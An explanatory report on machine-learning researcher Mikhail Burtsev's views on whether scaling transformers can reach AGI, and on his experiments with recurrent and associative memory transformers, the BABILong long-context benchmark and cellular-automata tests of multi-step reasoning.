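# Mikhail Burtsev on memory, cognitive architecture and the road to AGI

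## What Burtsev has said about the route to general AI

Mikhail Burtsev is a machine-learning researcher and a fellow at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences (LIMS). According to the London School of Economics, he also has a post there until November 2027. Before London he was scientific director of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI) in Moscow, and he set up and ran the neural networks laboratory at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, where he founded DeepPavlov, an open-source toolkit for building conversational AI. His LIMS staff profile lists his subjects as neural networks with added memory, AI-assisted mathematics and continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without it forgetting old ones.

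Language models have improved largely by getting bigger. People have long disagreed about whether making them bigger still is enough to produce an AI with human breadth, or whether they also need new parts. Burtsev has spent years building such parts, especially memory, but he has written very little about the dispute itself. The evidence for his views is a few interviews, one magazine article and the abstracts of his talks, in which he is more cautious than his research alone might suggest.

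Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. This is a common working definition, but not the only one, and Burtsev does not give his own in the texts discussed below.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a fixed stack of layers to predict the next one. In each layer, a step called attention combines information from different tokens. Full attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. This helps explain why a model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can use at once.

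Scaling means giving a model more parameters, data and computing power without changing its basic design. Burtsev's own work mostly changes the design. Some of it uses recurrence, which feeds a network's earlier state back into it so that computation can continue over many steps. Some of it adds a working memory. Psychologists use that term for the system that briefly holds and manipulates information. Its counterpart in Burtsev's papers is a set of extra tokens that the model can write to and read from. A cognitive architecture is more ambitious, a design for a whole mind or agent that specifies parts such as memory, planning and language and how they interact. Chain of thought needs no new parts, because the model simply writes out intermediate steps before its answer and can then read them back.

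### Goals and memory before the transformer

Burtsev was working on goals and memory before the transformer was introduced in 2017. Math-Net.Ru's *Burtsev, Mikhail Sergeevich*, which lists his Russian publications, includes a 2000 preprint on how purposeful behaviour might emerge through evolution, a 2002 sequel on hierarchies of goals, and a 2013 paper with K. V. Lakhman on short-term memory in goal-directed neural agents. The titles show only what the papers were about, but when Burtsev later complained that language models lacked goals, he was returning to a problem he had worked on for twenty years.

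The DeepPavlov project began on a boat. In *Where the world of neural networks is heading*, an interview from autumn 2020, Burtsev recalled a "foresight fleet" of 2015, several days of discussion on a ship on the Volga about technologies that might open new markets for Russian companies. The talk turned to personal assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and to how badly computers and people still understood each other. Out of this came iPavlov, the project behind DeepPavlov. In slides for it from 2017 Burtsev paired recurrent networks, for memory, with reinforcement learning, for planning, and he called conversation a step towards solving AI. (In reinforcement learning a system learns by trial and error from rewards.)

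That pairing is a small cognitive architecture, with one component that remembers and another that plans. Almost everyone processed language with recurrent networks in 2017, so the pairing shouldn't be read as a criticism of transformers.

### The 2020 interview

Burtsev's fullest statement about the direction of AI is his 2020 interview. He gave it in Russian, and this report quotes a machine translation, so individual words are weak evidence of what he meant.

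When the interviewer asked whether deep learning was approaching a limit, Burtsev said he thought reinforcement learning had begun to stall. After a boom that ran from Atari games to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, the field had gone a couple of years without qualitative change. He did not yet feel a limit in language. Researchers there had moved from recurrent networks to convolutional ones and then to the transformer, and with GPT, OpenAI's series of transformer language models, they had reached what he called "a purely extensive development".

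"Extensive" may sound dismissive, but it describes scaling accurately in the economists' sense of the word. Economists call growth extensive when output rises because someone has added more land or labour, and intensive when the same inputs yield more. Burtsev said that there still seemed to be room to achieve something new through scaling, that the upper limit in language was not yet visible, and that prediction in this area was almost impossible. Earlier in the conversation he had credited size with much of deep learning's success. He said that very large networks generalise surprisingly well, although classical theory gave little reason to expect a network with about as many parameters as training examples to do well on new data. He offered this as a slightly simplified intuition.

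Burtsev criticized GPT models for having "no purpose in life". He said they produced human-like text but could not tie it to a situation or to goals in the world. He named three lines of work that might help.

The first was to connect GPT to a logical picture of the world, such as Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph (a network of entities and the relations between them). GPT had been trained on an enormous amount of text containing many logical connections, and Burtsev thought enabling it to use such a knowledge base would be a leap forward. The second was to add a model that would steer the language model and its attached knowledge graph, and that developers could train to help people achieve their goals. Such an assistant would have to understand what the person says, work out the goal and the situation, and then plan actions. He thought reinforcement learning worked best for planning.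 His last suggestion was to use evolutionary methods to search for better network designs, though he considered the space of designs too large for quick results.

There is some tension here, because the component he wanted for planning came from the one field he had just described as stalled. He admitted that how to combine the parts was an open question. He hoped that improving hardware would "perhaps" let researchers join language models, knowledge graphs and reinforcement learning in 5 to 10 years, and he expected "a quantum leap in the machine's understanding of man" to follow.

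In this forecast, Burtsev predicted a better assistant that understands people and could then help with medical records, economic analysis or shopping, but he did not mention AGI. The forecast window runs from autumn 2025 to autumn 2030, so it is still open. He proposed no test for the leap, so reasonable people could disagree about whether it has already happened.

### A book and a podcast on the larger question

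There is little on record from Burtsev about AGI by name. He is the first-named author of *Strong Artificial Intelligence: On the Approaches to Superintelligence*, a 232-page Russian book published in Moscow in 2021. Smolin and Shen, in *How and why to overcome the barriers between us and AGI*, cite it for the claim that AGI has moved from science fiction to a practical goal since about 2017. That is their paraphrase of a book with several authors, and a statement in the book can be attributed to Burtsev individually only if it appears in a chapter he signed.

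He also discussed the question on a Russian podcast while he was at AIRI. The timecodes for *Trends in AI, NLP and the DeepPavlov Project* list less than two minutes on "hybrid AI", about twelve on what dialogue systems lack, a little over two on whether language models think, and nearly fourteen on the ethical problems of large models. They show which topics came up, but not which positions he took. He takes no position on the dangers of advanced AI in any of the texts quoted in this section, so it would be wrong to attribute his colleagues' alarm or calm to him.

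### Reading a book, and the limits of language models

In a 2023 interview with the technology news site Sifted, Burtsev discussed the Recurrent Memory Transformer, a design that reads a long text in segments and passes a small set of memory tokens from each segment to the next (Smith, 2023, *From 50 pages to all of Harry Potter*). With a book open, he said, "you can see only two pages", and earlier transformers worked only with what was on those pages. Recurrent memory lets the model collect important information from earlier pages and combine it with the current ones. He said the usual alternative was to keep past information in an outside database and fetch it when needed.

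The comparison is a good one, partly because it shows a drawback that Burtsev did not dwell on. A reader who carries only the gist forward has to decide what matters before knowing what anyone will ask. A database keeps every page, but the right one still has to be found. Both methods can fail on a long text, for these different reasons.

He also told Smith that recurrent memory would bring "better quality of reasoning and of remembering". Better remembering follows fairly directly from the design, but better reasoning was still a prediction at that point, since a model can have every relevant fact and still draw the wrong conclusion. The article ends with Smith's own suggestion that the research might have radically shortened the road to superhuman AI. Burtsev's examples were genomes and market data. The hosts of another podcast that year, in *Prompting LLM's with 1M words with Dr Mikhail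 Burtsev*, report that he similarly suggested the method would show its full potential only in harder applications than chat.

His most critical text on language models came a few months later. In *The Working Limitations of Large Language Models*, Burtsev, Reeves and Job (2024) warn managers against crediting the models with abilities they lack. They write that language models "are not built for complex reasoning" and that they learn to imitate elementary rules of logic in words but not to chain them together. Martin Reeves and Adam Job work at the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm. The piece first appeared in November 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model.

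In one example from Burtsev and colleagues, a model was told that 60% of the cabbages in a harvest were red and 50% were big, and was asked which of four statements must be false. The answer is the statement that no red cabbage was big. Only 40 of every hundred cabbages were not red, so at least ten of the fifty big ones must have been red. The model instead picked the statement that half the cabbages were small, which is consistent with the figures. The researchers also report that GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but only 33% of the time when the question named the mother and asked for the son.

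The general argument behind these examples is the part of the article most relevant to AGI. A language model chooses each token by probability, so every step of a long deduction has some chance of going wrong, and the errors accumulate. Burtsev and his two co-authors are just as doubtful about planning. They write that language models cannot "execute plans autonomously", and they cite research in which autonomous agents succeeded in about 10% of realistic tasks. That figure describes the agents of 2023 and is no guide to current ones, but the argument about accumulating errors does not depend on it.

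The article's remedies are similar to those Burtsev had proposed in 2020. Researchers could add reasoning engines that draw on knowledge graphs, train separate models to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, or build models for a single domain such as medicine. The article also says businesses should keep people in the loop, but its own evidence suggests that human oversight is of little use when the overseer believes the model. In a field experiment with more than 750 consultants, those who used GPT-4 on a simple business problem got it wrong 23% more often than those who worked without it, because the model argued so persuasively for its mistakes.

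The article is about reliability in business. It does not cover general intelligence or whether larger models would overcome these limits.

### Talks and profiles since 2025

Burtsev's recent public statements are almost entirely technical. His July 2025 lecture at the Royal Institution, which LIMS announced as *Decoding life with AI* (2025), was about reading genomes. In *Transformers with memory* (October 2025), he traced a line of designs from the first memory tokens to a model that answers questions over more than 50 million tokens. The abstract does not mention general intelligence.

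In January 2026, LIMS published *Probing AI's limits*, an article for general readers about Burtsev's experiments with cellular automata, rows of cells that all update together by one fixed rule. The article describes "an inherent architectural limit" on how far a transformer can reason, set by its number of layers. That phrase is the institute's wording, not a quotation from Burtsev. According to the article, he suggests that the next step is to build smaller models that use their layers more effectively, which could extend machine reasoning and also make it efficient enough to run on a laptop.

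Burtsev's latest talk, "Breaking the context barrier", is from 18 May 2026. LIMS's announcement, *Frontiers of AI* (2026), describes it as a talk on how explicit recurrent memory can turn transformers, which process a fixed window, into streaming systems with "trainable state". This state is an internal record that changes as the input arrives and that the model learns to use. The applications listed are large bodies of text, logs and time series. The nature of intelligence was the subject of the other talk that evening, by the mathematician Yang-Hui He.

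Memory has been a constant theme in Burtsev's work, from the neural agents of 2013 to the 2026 talk. He also kept to the idea of joining a language model to other components, at least up to the 2023 article. Continual learning, an interest listed in his current profile, already appears in the biography accompanying a September 2023 talk, MBZUAI's *Self-supervised DNA models and scalable sequence processing with memory augmented transformers* (2023).

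Burtsev no longer makes the complaint about goals or gives forecasts with dates. He has not explained why, but one possible reason is that he got part of what he wanted. In 2020 he wanted reinforcement learning to point a language model at what people want. By 2023 he and his co-authors were describing reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers serve as the reward, as a routine step in making ChatGPT. This training does not give a model plans of its own, but it makes it harder to call the model "completely aimless".

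### The argument in premises

Burtsev does not say in any of the texts above that scaling alone will never produce AGI, though readers who know his work sometimes take it to show this. Writing out the argument helps show how much a reader has to add to reach that conclusion.

1. A model that only predicts text has no goals and cannot tie its words to a situation in the world. Burtsev said this himself in 2020, about the GPT models of the day.
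2. A transformer works only with the text in its window. He said this to Smith in 2023. His research adds a further difficulty inside the window: LIMS sums up one of his papers as showing that attention loses clarity as the input gets longer.
3. Transformers have trouble with long chains of reasoning. Burtsev said so jointly with Reeves and Job, on the ground that errors accumulate. His experiments with cellular automata, including those in *Beyond Memorization* (2025), imply a second reason, that the number of layers caps how many steps a model can take without writing them down.
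4. Added memory, recurrence, knowledge graphs and planning would ease these weaknesses. He has said this piece by piece, in 2020 and 2023.
5. An AI with the full range of human abilities needs goals, a long memory and long chains of reasoning. The reader supplies this one.
6. More parameters, data and computing power will never provide them while the design stays the same. The reader supplies this as well.

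The first four premises support the modest conclusion that these parts are worth adding to transformers, which Burtsev plainly believes. The strong claim, that scaling cannot reach AGI, is an inference that needs all six premises. The fifth is plausible enough, though someone could ask whether an AGI needs its own goals or only the ability to pursue other people's. The strong claim depends mostly on the sixth.

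In 2020 Burtsev saw room for progress in language and no ceiling, which gives little support to the argument that scaling is not enough. The point about accumulating errors does not settle the matter either. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible chain roughly ten times longer. If a bigger model makes fewer errors per step, then scaling is a remedy for accumulating errors, though perhaps an expensive one. Independence is also a strong assumption, since a model will do better than the formula predicts if it notices and repairs its mistakes, and worse if it builds on them.

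The sixth premise gets better support from the fact that a fixed number of layers limits what a network can do in one pass, however well it is trained. But adding layers raises that limit, and is itself a form of scaling. Chain of thought can also get around the limit, since a model that writes down a step and reads it back can use all its layers again.

What counts as "the same design" is also unclear. An ordinary transformer can write out its reasoning, look things up in a database and be trained with reinforcement learning on long tasks. Someone who looks only at the network will say that the design has not changed and that scaling produced the gains. But the whole system combines a language model with a store of knowledge and a method for learning to plan, which is close to what Burtsev was asking for in 2020.

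## Experiments that add memory to transformers

Most of Burtsev's experiments concern the fourth premise, that adding parts such as memory would ease a transformer's weaknesses. From 2020 to 2024, he and his co-authors built a series of memory designs, most of which address a problem in the previous one. The gains are large on tests of finding and keeping facts, but smaller, and sometimes absent, on ordinary text.

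### Memory within a single text

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token in its input. That vector has to hold both the token's meaning in context and information about the text as a whole. Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues (2020) suspected in *Memory Transformer* that this mixing blurs the global information and makes it hard to retrieve. To fix this, they added 10 or 20 extra tokens at the start of the input. These memory tokens don't represent words, but attention treats them like any other tokens, so each layer can write to them and read from them.

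The researchers mainly tested the models on German-to-English translation, scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. A six-layer transformer scored 24.65 without memory, 25.07 with ten memory tokens and 25.58 with twenty. In smaller, four-layer models, memory raised the score only from 19.01 to 19.17 at best. When the team removed attention between the words, so that global information could travel only through the memory, the small models' scores fell to about 11, so memory was a poor substitute for ordinary attention, even though it helped as a supplement. Adding memory tokens to BERT, an existing language model, improved its results on six of nine language-understanding tasks.

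To test whether the trained model used its memory, Burtsev and colleagues removed the memory tokens. The twenty-token model's score fell from 25.58 to 3.87. Adding ten extra tokens to the same model lowered its score nearly as much, to 7.51, which weakens the evidence that it used its memory. The results show that the model depends on having the number of tokens it trained with, but we learn little from them about what it stores in those tokens.

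Vectors are hard to read, so one way to find out what a model stores in memory is to make the memory out of words. In *Complexity of Symbolic Representation in Working Memory of Transformer* (2024), Sagirova and Burtsev studied such a design, which they had introduced in 2022. As the model translates from Russian to English, it labels each token it produces as either translation or memory. It can write ten memory tokens and attend to them as it generates later tokens. Training scores only the translation, not what the model writes to memory.

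With the notes, BLEU rose only from 21.16 to 21.30 on transcripts of TED talks, while METEOR, a less strict measure of translation quality, rose from 40.93 to 48.81. But when the researchers stopped the translation from attending to the notes, METEOR fell only to 47.75, so most of its gain probably came from something other than reading them. After further training on each of four kinds of text, the model with notes had a higher BLEU score on two and a slightly lower score on the other two, film subtitles and software documents.

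The notes are often unimpressive. For a sentence about a man who could not lift his son, the model wrote "the" nine times and "it" once. Sagirova and Burtsev found that the model wrote more varied notes for harder texts, using about seven different tokens for software documents and most often only one for TED talks. But the model had learned to translate by training on TED talks, so the harder texts were also unfamiliar. Once it had trained on each kind of text, its notes for that kind became less varied, though they stayed somewhat more varied for harder texts.

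### Carrying memory from one segment to the next

Neither design helps with a text too long for the model to take in at once. Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022), in *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, answered this with the segment-by-segment design (RMT) that Burtsev later described to Smith. Write Xₜ for the tokens of segment *t* and Mₜ for the memory it receives from the segment before. The update is then

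[Rₜ, Yₜ, Wₜ] = Transformer([Mₜ, Xₜ, Mₜ]),  Mₜ₊₁ = Wₜ

The input includes a copy of the memory before the segment and another after it, because a token in this kind of model can attend only to what comes before it. The segment's tokens attend to the first copy, and the second copy's tokens attend to the segment. Yₜ is the model's output for the text. Wₜ, the updated second copy, becomes the memory for the next segment, and the model discards Rₜ, the output for the first copy.

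Training has to teach the model what to save. Suppose a fact appears in the first segment and the question about it in the fourth. A wrong answer shows up only in the fourth segment, so the model can learn to save the fact only if the correction reaches back to the first. RMT allows this by passing gradients, which are used to adjust the network's weights, back through the memory tokens. In 2022 the researchers passed gradients back at most four segments, because going further took a lot of computer memory and could make training unstable.

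The main baseline was Transformer-XL, an earlier design that stores vectors from every layer for recent tokens but passes no gradients back through them. RMT did better at copying and reversing sequences spread over many segments. It solved 99% of quadratic equations spread over six segments, as did a plain transformer given the whole problem at once, while Transformer-XL solved 93%. On a task of looking up values by their keys, Transformer-XL moved ahead of RMT at five segments.

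Transformer-XL and RMT performed about equally well on Wikipedia articles, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model with no memory scored 29.95, Transformer-XL with a store of 75 positions scored 24.68, and RMT with 25 memory tokens scored 24.85. RMT stored 25 vectors, while Transformer-XL stored 1,200 because it keeps one for each position in each of its 16 layers. Enlarging RMT's memory beyond about five tokens improved its predictions only slightly. The clearest gain on a practical task was in detecting extremely partisan news articles. Bulatov and colleagues added ten memory tokens to an existing model, RoBERTa, and its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 94.87 with one segment to 98.11 with four. The best earlier system in the comparison scored 96.60.

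Splitting a long text into segments also greatly reduces the computation needed to process it. For a text of 2,048,000 tokens, full attention compares 2,048,000², or about 4.2 trillion, pairs of tokens. If the text is divided into 4,000 segments of 512 tokens, attention within the segments compares 4,000 × 512², or about 1.05 billion, pairs, which is 4,000 times fewer, ignoring the memory tokens. The model's total computation falls by less, because its other layers must process every token either way. Bulatov, Kuratov and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Attention*, put the total reduction at this length at 29 times for a model with 175 billion parameters and up to 295 times for a small one.

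They also ran RMT on texts that long. To make training more stable, they began with one-segment texts and added a segment each time the model had learned to handle the current length, up to seven. A version of BERT with ten memory tokens then handled 4,096 segments, just over two million tokens. The tasks were to remember a fact from the start of the text, to find and remember a fact at a random point, and, hardest of the three, to combine two facts, such as the positions of two rooms relative to a third.

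Results on real text were weaker. Adding two memory tokens to GPT-2 improved its predictions of scientific papers, but giving it the preceding text helped more, at the expense of more computation. The team also tested memory on formal mathematical proofs, each preceded by a long list of relevant and irrelevant lemmas. Memory improved the predictions, but training on four or more segments brought no further gain on longer inputs. Bulatov and colleagues suspect that the model had mostly learned to store the beginning of a lemma that crossed a segment boundary and use it to predict the rest.

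### BABILong and the 50-million-token result

No standard test existed for texts of this length, so the group made one. *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) takes an older set of 20 simple reasoning tasks, in which characters move around and carry objects, and scatters the sentences through the text of real books. The model might have to work out where Mary is after thousands of pages about something else. Since a program generates the facts, the test can be any length, and a model cannot have memorised the answers.

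The paper's scores for commercial models are now out of date. On questions that needed one fact, GPT-4 stayed above 85% up to about 16,000 tokens and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to about 64,000. On questions that needed two facts, every large model fell below 85% once there was any background text. Fetching relevant passages from a database did not solve the problem. If Mary picks up the milk and later walks to the hallway, a search for "milk" finds the first sentence but misses the second, which is needed to work out where the milk is.

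RMT did far better than these models at long lengths, but the comparison was uneven. The recurrent models were trained on 10,000 examples per task, while GPT-4 had only a few examples in its prompt. When Kuratov and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples of the one-fact task, its accuracy became nearly constant across the lengths it could take, but remained lower than that of the recurrent models.

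RMT's own weakness was capacity, since everything it knows about the past has to fit into a handful of vectors. Rodkin, Kuratov and colleagues (2024), in *Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer*, gave each layer a larger store that works by association. After each segment, the layer turns its memory tokens into pairs of a key *k* and a value *v*, and updates a matrix A:

A ← A + β(v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

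Here v̄ is the value that A already returns for that key, φ is a fixed function, ⊗ multiplies two vectors to give a matrix, and β sets how strongly to write. The update subtracts the old value, so Mary's new location can replace her previous one instead of being added to it. In later segments, the model retrieves a value by using a similar key. In a separate test of such replacements, this model (ARMT) was trained on 50 key-value pairs and stayed accurate with 500.

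On BABILong, the improvement over RMT was greatest on questions that needed more than one fact. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers. Both models had about 140 million parameters and were trained on texts of at most 16,000 tokens.

| Facts needed | RMT, 1 million tokens | ARMT, 1 million | RMT, 10 million | ARMT, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 94.2 | 98.5 | 76.4 | 89.4 |
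| Two | 25.5 | 99.4 | 16.2 | 84.4 |
| Three | 24.8 | 72.1 | 21.0 | 37.0 |

ARMT's best-known result, 79.9% at 50 million tokens, is for one-fact questions and comes from the best single model. The average over three training runs was 49.6%, with a standard deviation of 40.4, so at least one run must have scored very low. On Wikipedia text, ARMT did no better than RMT, despite its larger memory. Rodkin and colleagues report that it tended to remember only the last segment. They attribute this to the training, not the design, and expect larger models to show more of ARMT's potential.

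### Titans and other rivals

In Titans, a design from Google researchers, the memory is a small neural network. Its weights change as the model reads, more so when a token is unexpected, and old contents gradually fade. *Titans* (2025) reports that a small version trained on BABILong beat RMT, GPT-4 and a Llama model that had a search tool and about 70 times as many parameters. The paper attributes the lead over RMT to capacity, since RMT compresses the past into 16 vectors. ARMT had addressed this weakness a few months earlier, but it is not among the baselines the paper names. In a test of the memory module's parts, removing the gradual forgetting lowered long-context accuracy from 92.7% to 85.6%.

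A newer design, ATLAS, soon outperformed Titans. *ATLAS* (2025) reports that Titans' accuracy drops at 10 million tokens, while ATLAS stays above 80%.

Two papers from 2026 report much worse results for models with a small fixed memory. *STILL* (2026) tests ways of converting Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, so that it stores only 256 tokens' worth of past text. With the paper's own method, the model answers every one-fact question correctly when there is no background text, 45% with 1,000 tokens of it and 10% with 4,000. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026), a version of the same model that attends mainly to the most recent 256 tokens falls from 84% to 12% over the same range. ARMT copes with 10 million tokens, even though it has only 145 million parameters. The likeliest explanation is that it had practised each task thousands of times. If so, its scores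 reflect that training as much as the memory design.

### From remembering facts to general intelligence

Kuratov and colleagues note that the original reasoning tasks were meant as prerequisites for any system that can converse with a person. Failing a prerequisite is therefore much stronger evidence about a system's abilities than passing one. For example, a model the size of GPT-2 can pass much of BABILong, but nobody would call it generally intelligent.

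BABILong doesn't test whether a model can decide what will matter. Each model trains on one type of question, so it can learn beforehand to save people's movements and ignore the rest. Kuratov and colleagues concede that the small vocabulary of names and objects makes this easier for trained models. They answer that the distracting facts use the same vocabulary, and that later versions could hide harder reasoning problems in the same way. The reader in Burtsev's book comparison doesn't know in advance what to remember. Predicting ordinary text is closer to that situation, and ARMT's extra capacity brought no gain there.

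General intelligence would also require combining many facts, but the BABILong questions in the table need at most three. Large commercial models have trouble with this too, though their scores come from other tests and can't be compared with ARMT's. On the synthetic half of *Oolong* (2025), where answers depend on information throughout a long text, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 90.9 at 8,000 tokens to 62.4 at 128,000, and GPT-5 from 85.6 to 46.4. On *CorpusQA* (2026), which tests analysis of whole document collections, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 at 128,000 tokens and 50.7 at a million. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent playing Pokémon that tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once its history grew well past 100,000 tokens. The report calls this anecdotal, but it suggests that a model can have its history available and still not use it well.

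In the two-million-token paper, Bulatov, Burtsev and colleagues write that full attention may still have an advantage over recurrent memory when resources are unlimited and the information is general. They suggest thinking of full attention as "an upper bound for RMT", because RMT works from a compressed record of the past. Results in *ATLAS* fit this view. On six tasks of recalling information from a text, an ordinary transformer averaged 53.6, ATLAS 43.7 and Titans 42.3. So the case for memory in these experiments is largely about saving computing resources, and it gives little support to the sixth premise, that scaling the present design can never be enough. Bulatov and colleagues also suggest that recurrence may help with complex step-by-step reasoning, but that claim needs its own tests.

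Lasting learning from experience is further off. ARMT's matrix starts at zero for each new text, so it carries nothing over from one book to the next. *Nested Learning* (2025) points out that designs like Titans, which update the memory's weights during reading, also lose what they learned once the text is gone. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt Titans independently and found that its memory module improved results over attention alone. But when they froze the rest of the network and let only the memory keep learning from new articles, accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place after 50 passes through the data. They suspect that the frozen part could not use what the memory had learned, and that the two would have to adapt together. *Nested Learning* proposes a different remedy, a chain of memories that update at different speeds, so that a slow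 one can keep what a fast one has overwritten.

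## Controlled tests of multi-step reasoning with cellular automata

Ordinary questions make it hard to test whether recurrence helps step-by-step reasoning, because a model may have seen the answers in training. Burtsev avoided this problem by using cellular automata. Each question uses a new rule drawn at random from billions, and the test rules never appear in training. The model has to work out the rule from a few rows of cells and then apply it.

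Rule 30, for example, sets each new cell to left XOR (centre OR right). OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. If the row wraps round at the ends, 00100 becomes 01110, which becomes 11001. The middle cell of the third row is 0 because it depends on three cells of the second row that are all 1, and 1 XOR (1 OR 1) is 0. To find the third row without writing down the second, someone can either hold the second row in their head or use a direct rule from the first row to the third, which has to look at five cells instead of three for each new cell.

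Burtsev used rules in which a cell's next state depends on five cells. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, such rules, compared with only 256 three-cell rules. A single rule for jumping several steps ahead soon becomes very large. One step depends on 5 cells, which can form 32 patterns, two steps on 9 cells and 512 patterns, and four steps on 17 cells and 131,072 patterns. Ten rows of 20 cells contain only 160 examples of what a cell becomes two rows later, too few to work out the two-step rule directly. In practice the model has to find the one-step rule and apply it twice in a single pass through its layers. A layer cannot use results from later layers, so the number of layers limits how many updates the model can make in one pass.

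### The 2024 study

In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) trained a four-layer transformer on 950,000 examples and tested it on 100,000 new ones. The model received ten rows as input. Burtsev estimated that all 32 patterns appear within about six and a half rows on average, and accuracy did level off after eight.

The model predicted 96% of the cells in the next row correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. When Burtsev trained it to predict a later row directly, it got 80% right for the second row and less than 75% for the third and fourth.

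To find the cause of the errors, Burtsev then gave the model the rule. This made it nearly perfect on the first two rows, but it still got only about 75% of cells right on the next two. Training it to output four rows at once raised accuracy on the second row to 95% and again left the next two at about 75%. Since the model had room to store every intermediate row, he concluded that it had too few layers. Tests with more layers supported this, as the model needed 2 layers to predict one row ahead, 4 for two rows, 7 for three and 10 for four.

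LIMS's account for general readers gives different figures, some of which match *Beyond Memorization*, a later paper Burtsev co-authored. That paper counts a row as correct only if all 20 cells are right.

| | LIMS | Burtsev, cells right | *Beyond Memorization*, whole rows right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next row | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Second row | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Third and fourth rows | about 20% | under 75% | under 25% |
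| Second row, given the rule | accuracy collapses | nearly perfect | no real gain |
| Second row, trained to output all four rows | 95% | 95% | no real gain |

The fall from 96% to 40% reported by LIMS compares accuracy on single cells with accuracy on whole rows. Whole-row accuracy did fall in the later paper, from 95% to 40%. But the claim that telling the model the rule did not help is wrong for the second row in the 2024 study. According to LIMS, the model got the third and fourth rows right only when they were trivial, all 0 or all 1.

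The model that scored 95% at the second step filled in all four rows in parallel and never read one back before producing the next. This differs from chain of thought, although LIMS presents the score as the result of generating the intermediate steps in that manner. When Burtsev did feed each predicted row back in, every version of the model did better than when it jumped ahead.

### What memory, recurrence and extra computation added

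*Beyond Memorization*, by Burtsev and eleven colleagues, first appeared in 2025, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published it in 2026. It is the closest his research comes to directly testing whether transformers need new parts to reason. The team compared four small, four-layer networks: an ordinary transformer, an LSTM (an older recurrent network), Mamba (which compresses what it has read into a running state) and ARMT, the associative version of the Recurrent Memory Transformer.

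All four models predicted the next row well, but only ARMT could also predict the one after it. The team thinks processing the rows in segments forced ARMT to keep the rule separate from the current state.

The researchers also tried adaptive computation time (ACT), which lets a network run a layer several times and learn when to stop. ACT is a form of test-time compute, computation done while a model is answering. It helped the ordinary transformer with the second row, but not with the third or fourth. In a variant where one model had to handle all four distances, the transformer got 32% of second rows right, ARMT 43%, and ARMT with ACT 85%. No version got more than 25% of fourth rows right. Running the layers a fixed three times often worked about as well as ACT, so much of the gain probably came from the extra computation itself.

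Writing out intermediate steps helped most. The team took a transformer that could already predict one row and trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for its final answer. It learned to write useful intermediate tokens and could then predict as far as the third row. When the researchers instead trained it on the correct intermediate rows, one token at a time, it got more than 90% right at every distance up to the fourth row, the furthest they tested. ARMT did slightly worse under the same training, so memory brought no advantage once the model could write out the steps.

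Adding layers helped less than the 2024 study suggests. Accuracy on the third row improved up to about 12 layers, but accuracy on the fourth stayed poor even with 16, whereas the 2024 model reached the fourth row with 10. The pattern of one more row for every two or three layers therefore describes one set-up and does not hold in general. The 2024 model was wider, could attend in both directions, was trained to predict the intermediate rows and was scored more leniently, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

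### Is writing out steps already recurrence?

An ordinary transformer that writes out its steps and reads them back already has a form of recurrence. On Burtsev's task, writing out the steps worked better than any of the added parts.

There are still reasons to want recurrence inside the network. Written steps take time and fill the context window, and someone may have to supply correct steps for training. *Beyond Memorization* calls this last point a huge limitation in its appendix, because "strong AGI systems should automatically learn to recursively apply rules to data". Burtsev's technical work rarely mentions AGI, and this is a passing remark in a paper with twelve authors. The team's reinforcement learning result weakens this objection, since that model learned to write intermediate steps without being shown correct ones. It got only as far as the third row, but the reasoning models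 now in wide use learn in a similar way.

Errors can also accumulate when a model works step by step. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) tested small networks on unseen rules in an 8 × 8 grid. Every network in its main comparison predicted at least 77% of cells correctly one step ahead, but the best completed only 64.2% of longer sequences correctly, and none of the others completed more than 18.9%.

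### Do shortcuts remove the need for depth?

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied finite-state machines, which have a fixed set of states and move between them as inputs arrive. They proved that a transformer can follow any such machine for *T* steps with a number of layers that grows only with log *T*. This seems to undercut the idea that long chains of reasoning need many layers.

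The shortcut combines steps instead of following them one by one. Each input is a function from old states to new states. One round of computation merges neighbouring functions into two-step functions, the next merges those into four-step functions, and so on, so eight steps take three rounds. Some machines allow even shorter solutions. For example, a single layer can tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s by counting them all at once. Liu and colleagues also found that transformers learn shortcuts in practice. They trained shallow models on 19 machines with sequences of 100 inputs, and for every machine the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate.

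The theorem applies to cellular automata only in a formal sense. A row of 20 cells is a finite-state machine with 2²⁰ (about a million) states. The width of the network in the proof grows with the number of states, and one part grows with the square of that number, which here is about a trillion. The network would also have to handle a new rule in every example, whereas Liu and colleagues trained each model on one machine.

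Some cellular automata have shortcuts for predicting later states without computing every step in between. Rule 150, one of the rules used in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), sets each cell to left XOR centre XOR right. After four steps, each cell is the XOR of its own starting value and the starting values of the cells four places to its left and right. But only 32 of the 4.3 billion five-cell rules are pure XORs, so randomly chosen training rules will almost never include one.

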